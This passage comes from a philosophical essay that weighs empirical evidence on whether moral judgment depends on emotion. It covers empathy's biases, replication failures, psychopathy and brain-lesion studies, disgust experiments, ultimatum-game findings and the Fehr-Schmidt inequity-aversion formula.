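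Anger can be partial too, as in Passos-Ferreira's example of lynch mobs. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) argues that Prinz needs to explain why partiality should disqualify empathy but not other emotions. Prinz suggests that anger and guilt may be partial only because empathy influences them, which is possible, but he gives no evidence.

Anger also has no proper target when nobody has done wrong, as may be the case if Ben is poor because he was born with a disability. Prinz accounts for such cases with what he calls concern, which is close to sympathy. When an addict takes another dose and feels wonderful, empathy would make an onlooker happy, while concern would make her worry. Prinz notes that people can even be concerned for a plant, which has no feelings to share. He doesn't think moral judgment depends on concern, because people are often concerned for someone only after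 judging that the person has been wronged.

### Is empathy partial, innumerate and easily steered?

Bloom accepts that empathy motivates people but objects to what it motivates them to do. Persson and Savulescu quote him describing it as "a spotlight focusing on certain people in the here and now". It favours people who are close or similar to us, takes no account of how many need help, and can turn us violently against anyone who hurts those we love.

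Some evidence that empathy is partial comes from a brain-imaging study, cited by Prinz, in which white and Chinese participants each responded more strongly to pain in members of their own group. Empathy is also easily influenced. Mock jurors recommended harsher sentences when the victim looked sad and lighter ones when the defendant looked sad, although a sad face is poor evidence of how much harm someone suffered or who was to blame.

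The classic evidence for the charge of innumeracy comes from research on charity. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) found that people gave more to "identifiable" victims, whom they read about as individuals, than to "statistical" victims, whom they knew only as part of a large number. Prompting donors to think analytically removed the difference, but according to the British Psychological Society, it did so by reducing gifts to the individual rather than increasing gifts to the many. The researchers concluded that "insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness".

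In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated and extended research on the effect and found no support for it. They estimated that identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in responses, with a 95% confidence interval that reached only 0.3%. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* page, part of an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only attempt and records it as a failure. If the gap in giving doesn't replicate, there is little reason to trust the finding about what closes it.

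Even before the failed replication, a meta-analysis of 41 effects from 22 experiments had found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed those experiments to correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate fell to 0.002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticises their statistical method, which can pull estimates of real effects towards zero. The reanalysis therefore calls for caution, but the failed replication doesn't depend on it.

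In another experiment, the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked 120 people what they would give towards an expensive treatment for either one sick child or eight. Some participants also got the children's names, ages and pictures, which raised contributions more for a single child than for the group. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, who imagined dividing a five-dollar payment between themselves and the appeal. Neither the details nor the number of children detectably changed what people offered or how much sympathy they reported.

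This null result counts against Bloom's claim that empathy favours the one over the many, since the Americans did not favour the single child. But it supports his claim that empathy is insensitive to numbers. Participants were told that $500,000 was needed, whether to save the one child or all eight, so each dollar did eight times as much good for the group, yet they offered the group no more. The test was limited because nobody could offer more than five dollars and each participant saw only one version of the appeal. People might treat eight children differently from one if they saw the two appeals side by side.

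### Correcting empathy

Hume noticed that people sympathise more with their countrymen than with foreigners, yet approve of the same moral qualities "in China as in England". He explained that people adopt a common point of view because they could never agree about anyone if each judged only from his own position.

Kauppinen develops this idea with the example of a beggar who politely asks a rich man for a coin. The rich man refuses and brushes past. An observer who empathises with the beggar will resent the rich man. But if she later hears the rich man complain that he worked hard for his money, and empathises with him, she may resent the beggar instead. She can settle her mixed feelings by siding with whichever man she knows better, but that deepens the conflict between the two men. Kauppinen thinks she should empathise less with people close to her and more with those who are distant or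 different, until she reaches a reaction that anyone who did the same could share.

Some evidence suggests that people can regulate their feelings in this way. Researchers showed Israelis a presentation likely to make them angry with Palestinians, and asked some of them to respond coldly and analytically, like scientists. These participants reported less anger and more support for conciliatory policies than the others, and a follow-up study found a similar effect five months later. Kauppinen admits that a scientist's detachment isn't the same as an impartial spectator's sympathy. The result supports Bloom's view at least as well as Kauppinen's, because the participants were trying to feel less, not to empathise with both sides.

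Persson and Savulescu propose to correct empathy through imagination. They define empathy as imagining another person's feeling rather than having it, which people can do on purpose. Someone who wants to care about a famine can imagine one person's hunger and remind herself that everyone else's is just as real. Persson and Savulescu expect her concern to grow, though not in proportion to the number of people starving.

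They also claim that empathy supports a separate sense of justice, which grew out of the tendency to repay good with good and harm with harm. In their view, this sense motivates people somewhat by itself, but correcting an injustice usually requires a sacrifice, which people are reluctant to make for those they don't care about. Unless Carla cares about Ben, she may keep her 2 euros even if she judges that Ana has treated him unfairly. Some empathy with Ana would also keep Carla from punishing her too harshly.

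All of this could be true of sympathy without empathy. Persson and Savulescu doubt that sympathy can occur without empathy, because the two have the same biases, and they think the best explanation is that empathy produces sympathy. But one of the biases they cite is the preference for single identifiable victims, which Maier and colleagues failed to find. Others, such as caring more about people we know, could come from familiarity or attention instead. Their argument from habit is better. A man who pulls a pedestrian out of the path of a bus has no time to empathise, but he may have acquired the habit of helping by empathising with people in the past. If so, empathy is important for moral development, even though he can now act without it.

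### What empathy adds to a known principle

Suppose Sheri's hospital has a rule that the neediest patients go first. Uncorrected empathy with Sheri leads people to break the rule, while fully corrected empathy would lead them to rank the patients as the rule does. Someone who already knows the rule doesn't need empathy to reach the right verdict. The idea that all the patients count equally doesn't come from empathy either. Hume and Kauppinen trace it to the need to agree with people in other positions, while Persson and Savulescu trace it to reasoning that someone's suffering is just as bad when we find them repellent.

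Empathy might still help people to follow the rule. Persson and Savulescu grant that people may, as Bloom argues, devise policies best without empathy, but they doubt that people would stick to them without it. They compare someone who knows that a small pain today is better than a much larger one next week, but is tempted to put off today's pain. Vividly imagining next week's pain can strengthen her resolve. Empathy used this way remedies weakness of will, so an agent without that weakness would not need it. Kant's grieving philanthropist does without it, and so would an optimiser whose objective was to treat the neediest patients first.

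Empathy may also help people see what a rule has left out. Passos-Ferreira discusses doctors in an intensive care unit for babies, who must decide for patients who cannot express what they want. She thinks the doctors need to imagine the treatment from the baby's point of view. Prinz says we can often learn about someone's distress by asking, but a baby can't answer. The doctors do need perspective-taking, but their concern leads them to use it for the baby's good, whether or not they feel any of the baby's distress.

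*Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* argues that Prinz defines both morality and empathy too narrowly. He treats moral competence as the ability to make moral judgments, learn to make them and act on them. In the paper's example, a robot that has been taught moral principles can judge and act by them, but to the robot they are "just some other rules". According to the paper, a morally competent agent must also feel bound by other people's demands and care about their needs. The paper also rejects Prinz's requirement that empathy match the other person's emotion, since some philosophers count any emotional response that fits the other person's situation as empathy. On that wider definition, much of what Prinz calls concern is a kind of empathy, and his disagreement with defenders of empathy is partly about words.

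The point about competence does not depend on how we define empathy. Suppose a mother tells the unfeeling official that the housing rule ignores families who sleep in their cars. If the official only checks whether the rule was applied correctly, she has missed the complaint. She has to understand the mother's situation and consider whether it is a reason to change the rule, but she can do both without feeling the mother's fear.

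## What do clinical cases and experiments show about moral judgment without emotion?

A philosopher can give the imaginary unfeeling official whatever abilities an argument needs, but nobody has found a real person with no emotions. Psychologists have instead studied people with psychopathic traits, who feel little empathy or guilt, and patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a brain region behind the forehead that links emotion to decisions. Philosophers have also drawn on research about autism, often on the outdated assumption that autistic people lack empathy. Other researchers have made ordinary people feel disgusted to test whether their moral judgments become harsher.

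### Can psychopaths tell moral wrongs from broken rules?

Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Trained raters score prison inmates on a standard checklist, while studies of the general public mostly rely on questionnaires. The traits vary in degree, and many studies of psychopathy include nobody a clinician would call a psychopath.

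The best-known test of whether such people understand morality is the moral/conventional task, which grew out of the psychologist Elliot Turiel's work with children in the 1970s. An experimenter describes a child who pushes another off a swing and a child who wears pyjamas to school, then asks whether each act is wrong and why, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened in another country. By age four, most children think that pushing is wrong whatever the teacher says, because it hurts someone, but that pyjamas would be fine at a school that allowed them.

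In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the task to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic prisoners, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The non-psychopaths answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopaths treated moral and conventional offences alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Prinz and several other philosophers concluded that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts. If they are right, psychopaths are not real-life amoralists, which would help internalists. It would also suggest that people need empathy to learn what "wrong" means.

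But *Psychopaths and blame* explains that the psychopaths tended to deny that any of the acts would be acceptable, no matter who allowed it. This mistake was surprising, because someone who thought that hitting was merely against the rules should have said that it would be fine with the teacher's permission. Blair suspected that the prisoners wanted to look reformed, and those hoping for release would have had good reason to condemn talking in class as firmly as hitting.

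Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, removed this incentive. They told 109 offenders that half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asked them to identify which ones. A prisoner who wanted to make a good impression now had to answer correctly. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately the offenders answered, although IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did.

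Blair's result is weak evidence, because the later study had more than five times as many participants and a better method. It is also doubtful whether the task measures moral understanding. When Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker matched moral and conventional offences for how serious children thought they were, the children no longer treated them differently. An adult who failed the task might therefore understand morality but have unusual views about which offences are serious.

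### Small differences in judgment

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies that had used other tests, with 4,376 participants in total. In some tests, participants responded to sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. In others, they gave reasons for their judgments. For example, someone who thinks that a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife might appeal to the value of life, or only to what the man stands to gain.

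The average correlation between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The traits therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in judgment. The published samples averaged 0.18, compared with 0.03 for the seven unpublished ones. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it suggests even 0.14 may be too high.

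Part of this small difference may not be a defect. Marshall and colleagues scored a willingness to sacrifice one person for five as a sign of abnormal judgment, but utilitarians, who want the best total outcome, think it is correct. Gawronski and Ng (2024) also point out in *Beyond Trolleyology* that the answer is ambiguous. Someone may agree to the sacrifice because they care more than most people about the five, or because they mind killing less.

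Gawronski and Ng distinguish the two by changing what is at stake. In one of their dilemmas, a hospital director can stop a virus from spreading by giving an infected student a medicine that will kill her. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one version, but only causes stomach cramps in another. A director who would give the medicine in both versions isn't trying to save as many lives as possible.

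Psychopathic traits may affect what people choose more than what they judge. For *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 French students about ten dilemmas. In one, deadly fumes are spreading towards 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system could divert them to a room where one patient is asleep. The students answered separately whether diverting the fumes would be acceptable and whether they would do it. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice the one person, but no more likely to call it acceptable.

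This weakly supports the popular idea that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. The result for total scores barely reached significance (p = 0.048), and the "choices" were only answers on a questionnaire. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021), which also separated judging from choosing, found no meaningful relation between criminal offenders' total psychopathy scores and their moral decisions, though some components of psychopathy were related to those decisions.

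Psychopathic traits may be more clearly related to moral judgment when the question is about a victim's feelings. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, asked 40 adults how acceptable it would be to make certain remarks to another person, including sad ones such as "I don't want to be friends anymore" and threats such as "You better watch your back". People with more psychopathic traits found the threats more acceptable (r = 0.35). The traits had no detectable relation to how much weight people gave to harm in moral questions, which a second questionnaire measured (r = −0.13).

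Because the two questionnaires differ in many ways, Cardinale and Marsh then wrote sets of matching stories in which the victim was hurt, frightened, both or neither. Psychopathic traits again affected judgments about causing fear but had little effect on judgments about physical harm. They quote a prison interview with a psychopathic sex offender who knew that his victims were frightened but did not see why it mattered: "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant."

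The finding about fear is more secure than the one about physical harm. Forty people are too few to rule out a modest relation. Also, when Marshall and colleagues separately examined which moral concerns people find important, those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (r = −0.26).

Feeling less for a victim does not always make a verdict worse. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic prisoners were more lenient than other prisoners towards people who had hurt someone by accident. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* (Buon, Seara-Cardoso and Viding, 2016) offers a model that would explain this. Suppose Mr Blue is on a swing and hits Mr Red, who is standing behind him. An onlooker reacts to Mr Red's pain and starts to blame Mr Blue, then realises that he meant no harm and suppresses the blame. An onlooker who is indifferent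 to Mr Red's pain has no blame to suppress, so she excuses Mr Blue more readily, which is the right verdict if he wasn't careless.

This evidence gives some support to the claim that feeling for victims influences certain moral judgments, especially about acts that frighten people, but it doesn't show that psychopaths lack moral judgment.

### Brain damage in adulthood and in childhood

Adults who suffer vmPFC damage often keep their intelligence and their knowledge of moral rules but start to behave badly or recklessly. In the classic case, a man known as EVR could still reason well about social and moral problems after surgeons removed a brain tumour, but he lost his job and savings, and his 17-year marriage ended in divorce.

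Damage in early childhood seems to impair moral judgment more than damage in adulthood. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal injuries before they were 16 months old. Both lied and stole without much guilt, and they reasoned about moral dilemmas as young children do, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. In a larger comparison in 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues reported that patients with vmPFC damage from childhood were more willing than other people to endorse breaking moral rules or hurting someone for their own benefit. Patients whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected such acts, as most people do.

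This is the best clinical evidence that people need emotion to *become* moral. Perhaps EVR could still judge well because he had learned right from wrong while his emotions worked normally. But the vmPFC also helps people learn from reward and punishment in general, so the children may have had trouble learning rather than a specific lack of moral feeling. Damage in adulthood also changes judgment somewhat, since patients with such damage are more willing than other people to endorse pushing the man off the footbridge.

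The more obvious change after adult damage is in conduct. In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel (2018) tested eight patients with vmPFC damage, eight people with damage elsewhere in the brain and eight healthy people. Each participant overheard a man chatting about everyday matters, then played 20 rounds of an ultimatum game with him, offering him a share of 10 dollars each round. They then overheard a second man grieving for his dead son and played the game with him. Both men were actors on tape. All 16 comparison participants offered more in total to the grieving man. Of the eight vmPFC patients, only two clearly did, two hardly changed their offers and four offered him less.

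The patients had not missed the point of what they heard. Seven of the eight wrote afterwards that they had felt sorry, sad, sympathetic or compassionate, or described the man as sad. One wrote of "compassion for what he is experiencing". On a rating scale their empathy rose less than that of the other groups, but with so few people Beadle and colleagues could not tell whether the groups really differed. It is therefore unclear whether the patients felt less, or felt much the same and didn't act on it. The game also gives a selfish reason to make decent offers, since the other player can refuse. (When vmPFC patients are the ones who receive offers, they reject unfair ones unusually often.)

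*Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (Moretto, Sellitto and di Pellegrino, 2013) reports a similar gap between principle and practice in a game without that complication. An investor sends money to a second player, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. If the investor sends 5 euros, the second player receives 15 and may keep it all. Ten patients whose vmPFC was damaged in adulthood returned less than comparison participants did. Yet all the groups had the same average score on a questionnaire about repaying kindness with kindness and harm with harm.

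### Are these patients amoralists?

The philosopher Adina Roskies uses patients like EVR as evidence against internalism, the view that no one can sincerely make a moral judgment without being moved by it. In *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003), she argues that these patients still understand moral words, since they learned them before the injury and still use them correctly. They also give normal moral verdicts. But emotionally charged pictures, which make most people sweat slightly, produce no such response in them. Roskies takes this as a sign that their moral judgments, though sincere, do not motivate them.

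Patients with acquired damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex are better examples of amoralists than psychopaths are, because nobody doubts that they once had ordinary moral concepts. The argument from these patients against internalism, the view that moral judgment necessarily motivates, is weak where it infers a lack of motivation from a missing skin response. Sweating is a sign of arousal, and a person may be motivated without it, as Hume's calm passions suggest. Most of the evidence also concerns judgments about other people, such as that a character in a story ought to repay a debt, whereas internalism is about judging, with the money in hand, that I ought to repay it now.

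Even if Roskies is right about the patients, Michael Smith's version of internalism could still be true, since it makes an exception for practical irrationality. Patients who make disastrous decisions about money and friends may well be practically irrational. The cases count most against the stronger view that moral judgment always motivates, even in people who are practically irrational.

In *Feeling for others*, Heidi Maibom argues that some people with frontal lobe damage can feel neither empathy nor sympathy and yet are motivated not to harm others. She is responding to the claim that nobody can have this motivation without one of those feelings. She adds that there are plenty of other motives for restraint. Someone may not hit an enemy for fear of getting hurt, or from reluctance to add to a cycle of violence.

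It is unclear whether such patients feel no sympathy, given what Beadle and colleagues' participants wrote about the grieving man. The other motives Maibom describes do not depend on the patients, though, and are familiar from ordinary life. Her conclusion also covers only refraining from harm, so it is compatible with the experiments on money, in which the patients hurt nobody but failed to be generous or to repay trust. Sympathy may matter more for helping people than for not harming them.

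Fear of getting hurt, however, is an emotion and hardly a moral motive. Reluctance to add to a cycle of violence is a better example for the view that morality can do without feeling, because it could come from a judgment about consequences.

### Conscientiousness and autism

Jeanette Kennett's *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) compares conscientious autistic people with psychopaths. Many psychologists then thought that both groups lacked empathy. Kennett argues that if this lack made psychopaths indifferent to morality, it should make autistic people indifferent too. She concludes that psychopaths are indifferent because they lack respect for reasons, which she considers the core of moral agency.

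The obvious reply is that "empathy" means different things when applied to autistic people and to psychopaths. An autistic woman may have difficulty with perspective-taking, and so find it hard to tell from a friend's face or hints that he is upset, but once she knows, she may be as concerned as anyone. A psychopath may see at once that the friend is upset and not care. On this account, some autistic people are conscientious partly because they care about others, so they are not examples of morality without sympathy. Blair's finding that autistic children distinguish moral from conventional wrongs fits this reply.

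Research since 2002 has also weakened the premise that autistic people lack empathy. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues measured people's brain responses while someone close to them was in pain. Weaker responses were associated with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings, and not with autism itself. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people, but about half of them don't have it.

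Difficulties with perspective-taking may also be mutual. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, calls this the "double empathy problem", since non-autistic people often misread autistic people too. The evidence is mixed. If the idea is right, communication should suffer most when autistic and non-autistic people talk to each other. But in a 2025 study by Catherine Crompton and colleagues, autistic, non-autistic and mixed groups did about equally well at passing information along a chain of people.

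Kennett's comparison makes it likely that someone who often misreads other people can still be thoroughly conscientious, but it doesn't prove that people can be moral without sympathy. There is no reason to expect all autistic people to have the same moral motive. Some may rely more on principle than on sympathy, as some non-autistic people do.

### Does disgust make verdicts harsher?

If emotions cause moral judgments, adding emotion should change them. Researchers have favoured disgust for testing this, partly because it is easy to produce in a laboratory. The philosopher Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits into his glass before drinking from it. Many thought this would be wrong even if the host allowed it, as if it were a moral offence and not just bad manners. People who were easily disgusted were more likely to think so. Nichols proposed that moral rules are rules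 backed by strong feeling.

Edward Royzman and colleagues suspected that thinking about the spitting had influenced how people then described their sensitivity to disgust. When they measured sensitivity two weeks beforehand, the correlation disappeared, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whether people thought the act harmed anyone did predict their answers.

Other experimenters had people judge offences while exposed to a source of disgust unrelated to the offence, such as a bad smell, or after watching a revolting film clip. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 such studies in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015). On average, disgust made verdicts harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small effect that vanished when they corrected for journals' preference for positive results. Simone Schnall and colleagues, who had run some of the original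 experiments, objected that disgust should influence only certain people, such as those who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

Bad tastes and smells had looked more promising than other ways of inducing disgust. Prinz and two colleagues found that students who drank something bitter condemned offences more harshly than those who drank water or something sweet. In 2020 Eric Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 laboratories with 1,137 participants, and the bitter drink did not make judgments harsher.

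Prinz's theory of moral judgment is compatible with the failure of his experiment, because the theory concerns bad feelings *towards the offence*, which a bitter drink doesn't produce. The null results count against the cruder causal claim that moral verdicts depend on whatever emotion a person happens to feel at the time. They also remove what had seemed to be the most direct experimental support for the constitutive claim.

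### How far the human evidence reaches

Blair tested ten psychopaths, Beadle and colleagues eight patients, and Anderson and colleagues two. Studies this small can miss real differences or produce striking results by chance. This is one reason to trust the sorting task with 109 offenders more than Blair's original study. Patients with damage confined to the vmPFC are rare, and those whose damage dates from infancy are rarer still, so larger studies of them will take a long time.

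The people in these studies also still have many emotions. Psychopaths can be furious, and if moral judgment consists partly of anger, as Prinz holds, their moral judgments may be as emotional as anyone's. People with psychopathic traits also differ in what they lack. In *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities* (Petrova 2026), a journalist describes a study in which very callous people had trouble feeling what others felt, while very antisocial people mainly had trouble understanding others' points of view. A single psychopathy score combines these two problems. No clinical group comes close to feeling nothing, so intact moral judgment in these groups cannot show that an agent without feelings could make moral judgments.

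The patients and offenders in these studies also all grew up among people who feel. Even the two patients injured as infants had parents who scolded and comforted them, and they learned words like "cruel" and "unfair". An offender who correctly classes hitting as a moral wrong and talking in class as a breach of convention may have learned the difference from adults who were upset when he hit someone. These results therefore don't test the collective claim, that a society's norms depend on its members' feelings.

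## Does recognising or resisting unfairness depend on emotion?

Some vmPFC patients agreed that people should repay kindness, yet returned less than others did when someone had trusted them with money. Someone can likewise judge an offer unfair and still accept it, as Ben might if Ana offered him 2 of her 10 euros. In the ultimatum game, researchers can measure both the judgment and the response by asking players to rate how fair an offer is and counting how often they refuse it. Players who refuse give up real money, so refusal is stronger evidence of motivation than an answer on a questionnaire.

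But Ben's motivation may not be moral. He could refuse because he resents how Ana treats him, without caring how she treats anyone else.

### Brain responses to unfair offers

Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to proposals for splitting 10 dollars. Each player met ten partners, then got one offer from each and ten from a computer. The experimenters had fixed all the offers in advance. Everyone accepted even splits. Players often refused offers of 1 or 2 dollars, more often when the offer came from a person than from the computer.

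Unfair offers from people increased activity in the anterior insula, a region that also responds to pain, disgust and anger. The insula responded more to offers of $1 than of $2, and less when an unfair offer came from the computer. Players with stronger responses refused more of the unfair offers (the correlation was 0.45 in the right insula). Sanfey and colleagues took this as evidence that negative emotion leads people to refuse them.

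That is plausible, but the insula also responds to hunger and thirst, so activity there doesn't prove that someone is angry. A correlation also doesn't show that the activity caused the refusals. Studies of brain damage provide more direct evidence. According to *Lesion evidence for a causal role of the insula*, patients with insula damage accepted 49% of offers of 2 euros out of 10, while patients with damage elsewhere accepted 25%. The two groups accepted even splits about equally often.

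The insula may respond to unfairness towards other people as well as towards oneself. *Neural components of altruistic punishment* (Du and Chang, 2015) describes an experiment in which it also responded to unfair offers made to others.

### A sedative changes what people do

Gospic, Mohlin and colleagues (2011), in *Limbic Justice*, tried to weaken the emotional reaction with a drug. They gave 18 people oxazepam, a sedative used to treat anxiety, and 17 others a placebo. An hour later, each participant lay in a scanner and watched 45 short films. A stranger proposed an even split in 15 films, proposed to keep 80% in another 15, and made no proposal in the rest. The strangers named their own share last, so the researchers knew exactly when an offer turned out to be unfair. Three randomly chosen films counted for real money.

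Nobody refused an even split. The placebo group refused 37.6% of the unfair offers, but the group given the sedative oxazepam refused only 19.0%. The oxazepam group also had a weaker response to unfair offers in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and aggression. Yet the two groups later rated the offers about equally unfair.

The drop in refusals is large, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. It just reached significance (p = 0.049) on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have roughly doubled the p-value. The placebo group also had fewer men, and when Gospic and colleagues controlled for gender, the p-value rose to 0.0675. The researchers did not ask participants how angry they were, so the drug may have reduced their anger or only made them less inclined to object.

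If the result holds up, it supports the causal claim about conduct, that people are less likely to act on the same verdict when their emotional reaction is weaker. It doesn't show that they could have reached the verdict without emotion, because the sedated players still had feelings and had known since childhood that taking 80% is greedy.

Some evidence suggests that people can also resist unfairness without fully recognising it. Gospic and colleagues cite a study by Haruto Takagishi and others in which preschoolers refused unfair offers even though they had no explicit concept of unfairness.

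Damage to the amygdala has less consistent effects than the sedative. Scheele, Mihov and colleagues (2012), in *Amygdala Lesion Profoundly Alters Altruistic Punishment*, tested identical twins who had lost much of the amygdala on both sides to a rare disease. Both women found emotional pictures less arousing than healthy women did, but rated the fairness of offers normally. One twin refused even some fair offers when the stakes were high. The other accepted most unfair offers but refused all of the most unfair ones when the stakes were high. Scheele and colleagues suggest that she was following an all-or-nothing rule, which would make her a real case of someone resisting unfairness by rule. They also allow that she may have refused those offers because only an extreme offer was enough to arouse her.

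### Does refusing take self-control?

Resisting unfairness may depend on self-control as well as anger. Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006), in *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that helps people keep to a goal and restrain impulses. They stimulated the right side in 19 people and the left side in 17, and gave 16 others a sham treatment. Participants then responded to offers of 4, 6, 8 or 10 Swiss francs out of 20.

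People accepted 9.3% of the lowest offers after the sham treatment, 14.7% after stimulation on the left and 44.7% after stimulation on the right. Nobody in the other groups accepted all of the lowest offers, but 37% of the right-side group did. They also accepted them almost as quickly as even splits, as if they felt little conflict. But all three groups rated the lowest offer as about equally unfair.

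Sanfey and colleagues had suggested that this region helps people pursue money despite an urge to refuse. If so, suppressing it should have led to more refusals. Knoch and colleagues concluded instead that the region helps people resist the temptation to take the money.

Later results conflict. *Brain stimulation reveals distinct motives underlying reciprocal punishment and reward* reports that magnetic stimulation of the same region again made people punish greedy splits less. But in *Causal Role of the Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex in Organizational Fairness Perception*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used a weak electric current and found more refusals. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* reports that people with more self-control accept unequal splits more often. Perhaps some people need self-control to turn down money, while others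 need it to accept an insulting offer.

### Why do some patients refuse more often?

In *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, Koenigs and Tranel (2007) had patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage respond to 22 proposers, each with 10 dollars to divide. The patients refused offers of 1, 2 and 3 dollars more often than the comparison groups did. If anger makes people refuse low offers, people with blunted emotions should refuse them less often, which is the opposite of this result.

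This is puzzling because the same kind of patient is unusually willing to push the man off the footbridge, which researchers usually attribute to *weak* emotion. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that a simple change in emotional responsiveness cannot explain both results. It also notes that the dilemmas are hypothetical, whereas players in the game win or lose real money.

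Koenigs and Tranel think the vmPFC normally helps people control their emotions. On this view, a patient with vmPFC damage gets angry at a low offer like anyone else but cannot restrain the anger, and so turns down money that a healthy person would take.

*Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage* (Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino, 2009) proposes that the patients care less about the money. In most versions of the game, the offer is only a number on a screen and the experimenter pays at the end. Patients who have trouble valuing abstract or future rewards would therefore see little loss in refusing. To test this, the researchers had seven patients play two versions of the game. In one, the patients only saw the offer on a screen. In the other, they also received an envelope containing the cash, which they could open if they accepted.

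The patients refused offers more often than healthy people did when the offer was only shown on a screen, but about as often when the cash was in front of them. If uncontrolled anger explained their refusals, they should have refused the cash more often too. They also refused offers from a computer as often as offers from people, although they said the computer made them less angry.

Moretti and colleagues have the better explanation of their own results, but it remains tentative because they tested only seven patients. They also couldn't tell whether seeing the money or getting it at once made the difference. The original finding is uncertain too. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviews the research on such patients and mentions a more recent study in which the patients were more willing than others to accept unfair offers. Most studies include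 ten patients or fewer, whose injuries differ in cause, location and extent.

It is also unclear whether these patients refused without emotion. They reported as much anger as other people. But when Moretti and colleagues measured sweating in five of them, they sweated no more in response to unfair offers than to fair ones, whereas healthy players sweated more in response to unfair offers. The patients may have felt little anger if William James was right that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes, but they may have been as angry as anyone if anger is mainly an evaluation of what someone has done.

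### Fairness as a formula

A machine could refuse unfair offers without any of this. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr, who later worked on the stimulation experiment with Knoch, and Klaus Schmidt published a formula for inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal outcomes. For a player who gets *x* while the other player gets *y*, the value of the outcome is:

value = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

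The player starts with the value of their own money and subtracts a penalty for any gap between the two players. If the other player is ahead, the penalty is the gap multiplied by α, often called the envy weight. If the player is ahead, it is the gap multiplied by β, the guilt weight. Because of the "max" terms, only one penalty applies at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

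The optimiser that turned down 2 of Ana's 10 euros had an envy weight of 0.5, which made the offer worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Suppose Ben has the same envy weight. For any offer *s* up to 5, the gap is 10 − 2*s*, and the offer is worth *s* − 0.5 × (10 − 2*s*) = 2*s* − 5. That equals zero when *s* is 2.5, so Ben refuses anything less and accepts anything more. With an envy weight of 1, he would refuse anything below about 3.33. He would accept an even split at any envy weight.

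The guilt weight affects what Ana offers. If she knows Ben's threshold, she can keep 7.5, which is 5 more than he gets. With a guilt weight of 0.2, that split is worth 7.5 − 0.2 × 5 = 6.5 to her, more than the 5 she would get from an even split. With a guilt weight of 0.6, it is worth only 4.5, so she offers him half.

Krajbich, Adolphs and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt*, used a model of this kind to study six vmPFC patients. The patients gave less money away than other people did and were less trustworthy, and their guilt weight in the model was unusually low. The researchers calculated that weight from the patients' choices, not from how guilty they felt, so a generous person who never felt guilty would get a high weight.

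### Does the formula replace the emotion?

When applied to people, the formula only describes behaviour. Ben's envy weight of 0.5 could come from anger, pride or a rule his parents taught him. But an optimiser programmed with the formula as its objective will refuse an offer of 2 without feeling anything. An agent can therefore turn down an unfair offer without emotion, which refutes the universal claim for at least one kind of conduct. This does not refute the claim for moral judgment or moral motivation, because an optimiser can avoid unequal outcomes without having any view about whether they are wrong.

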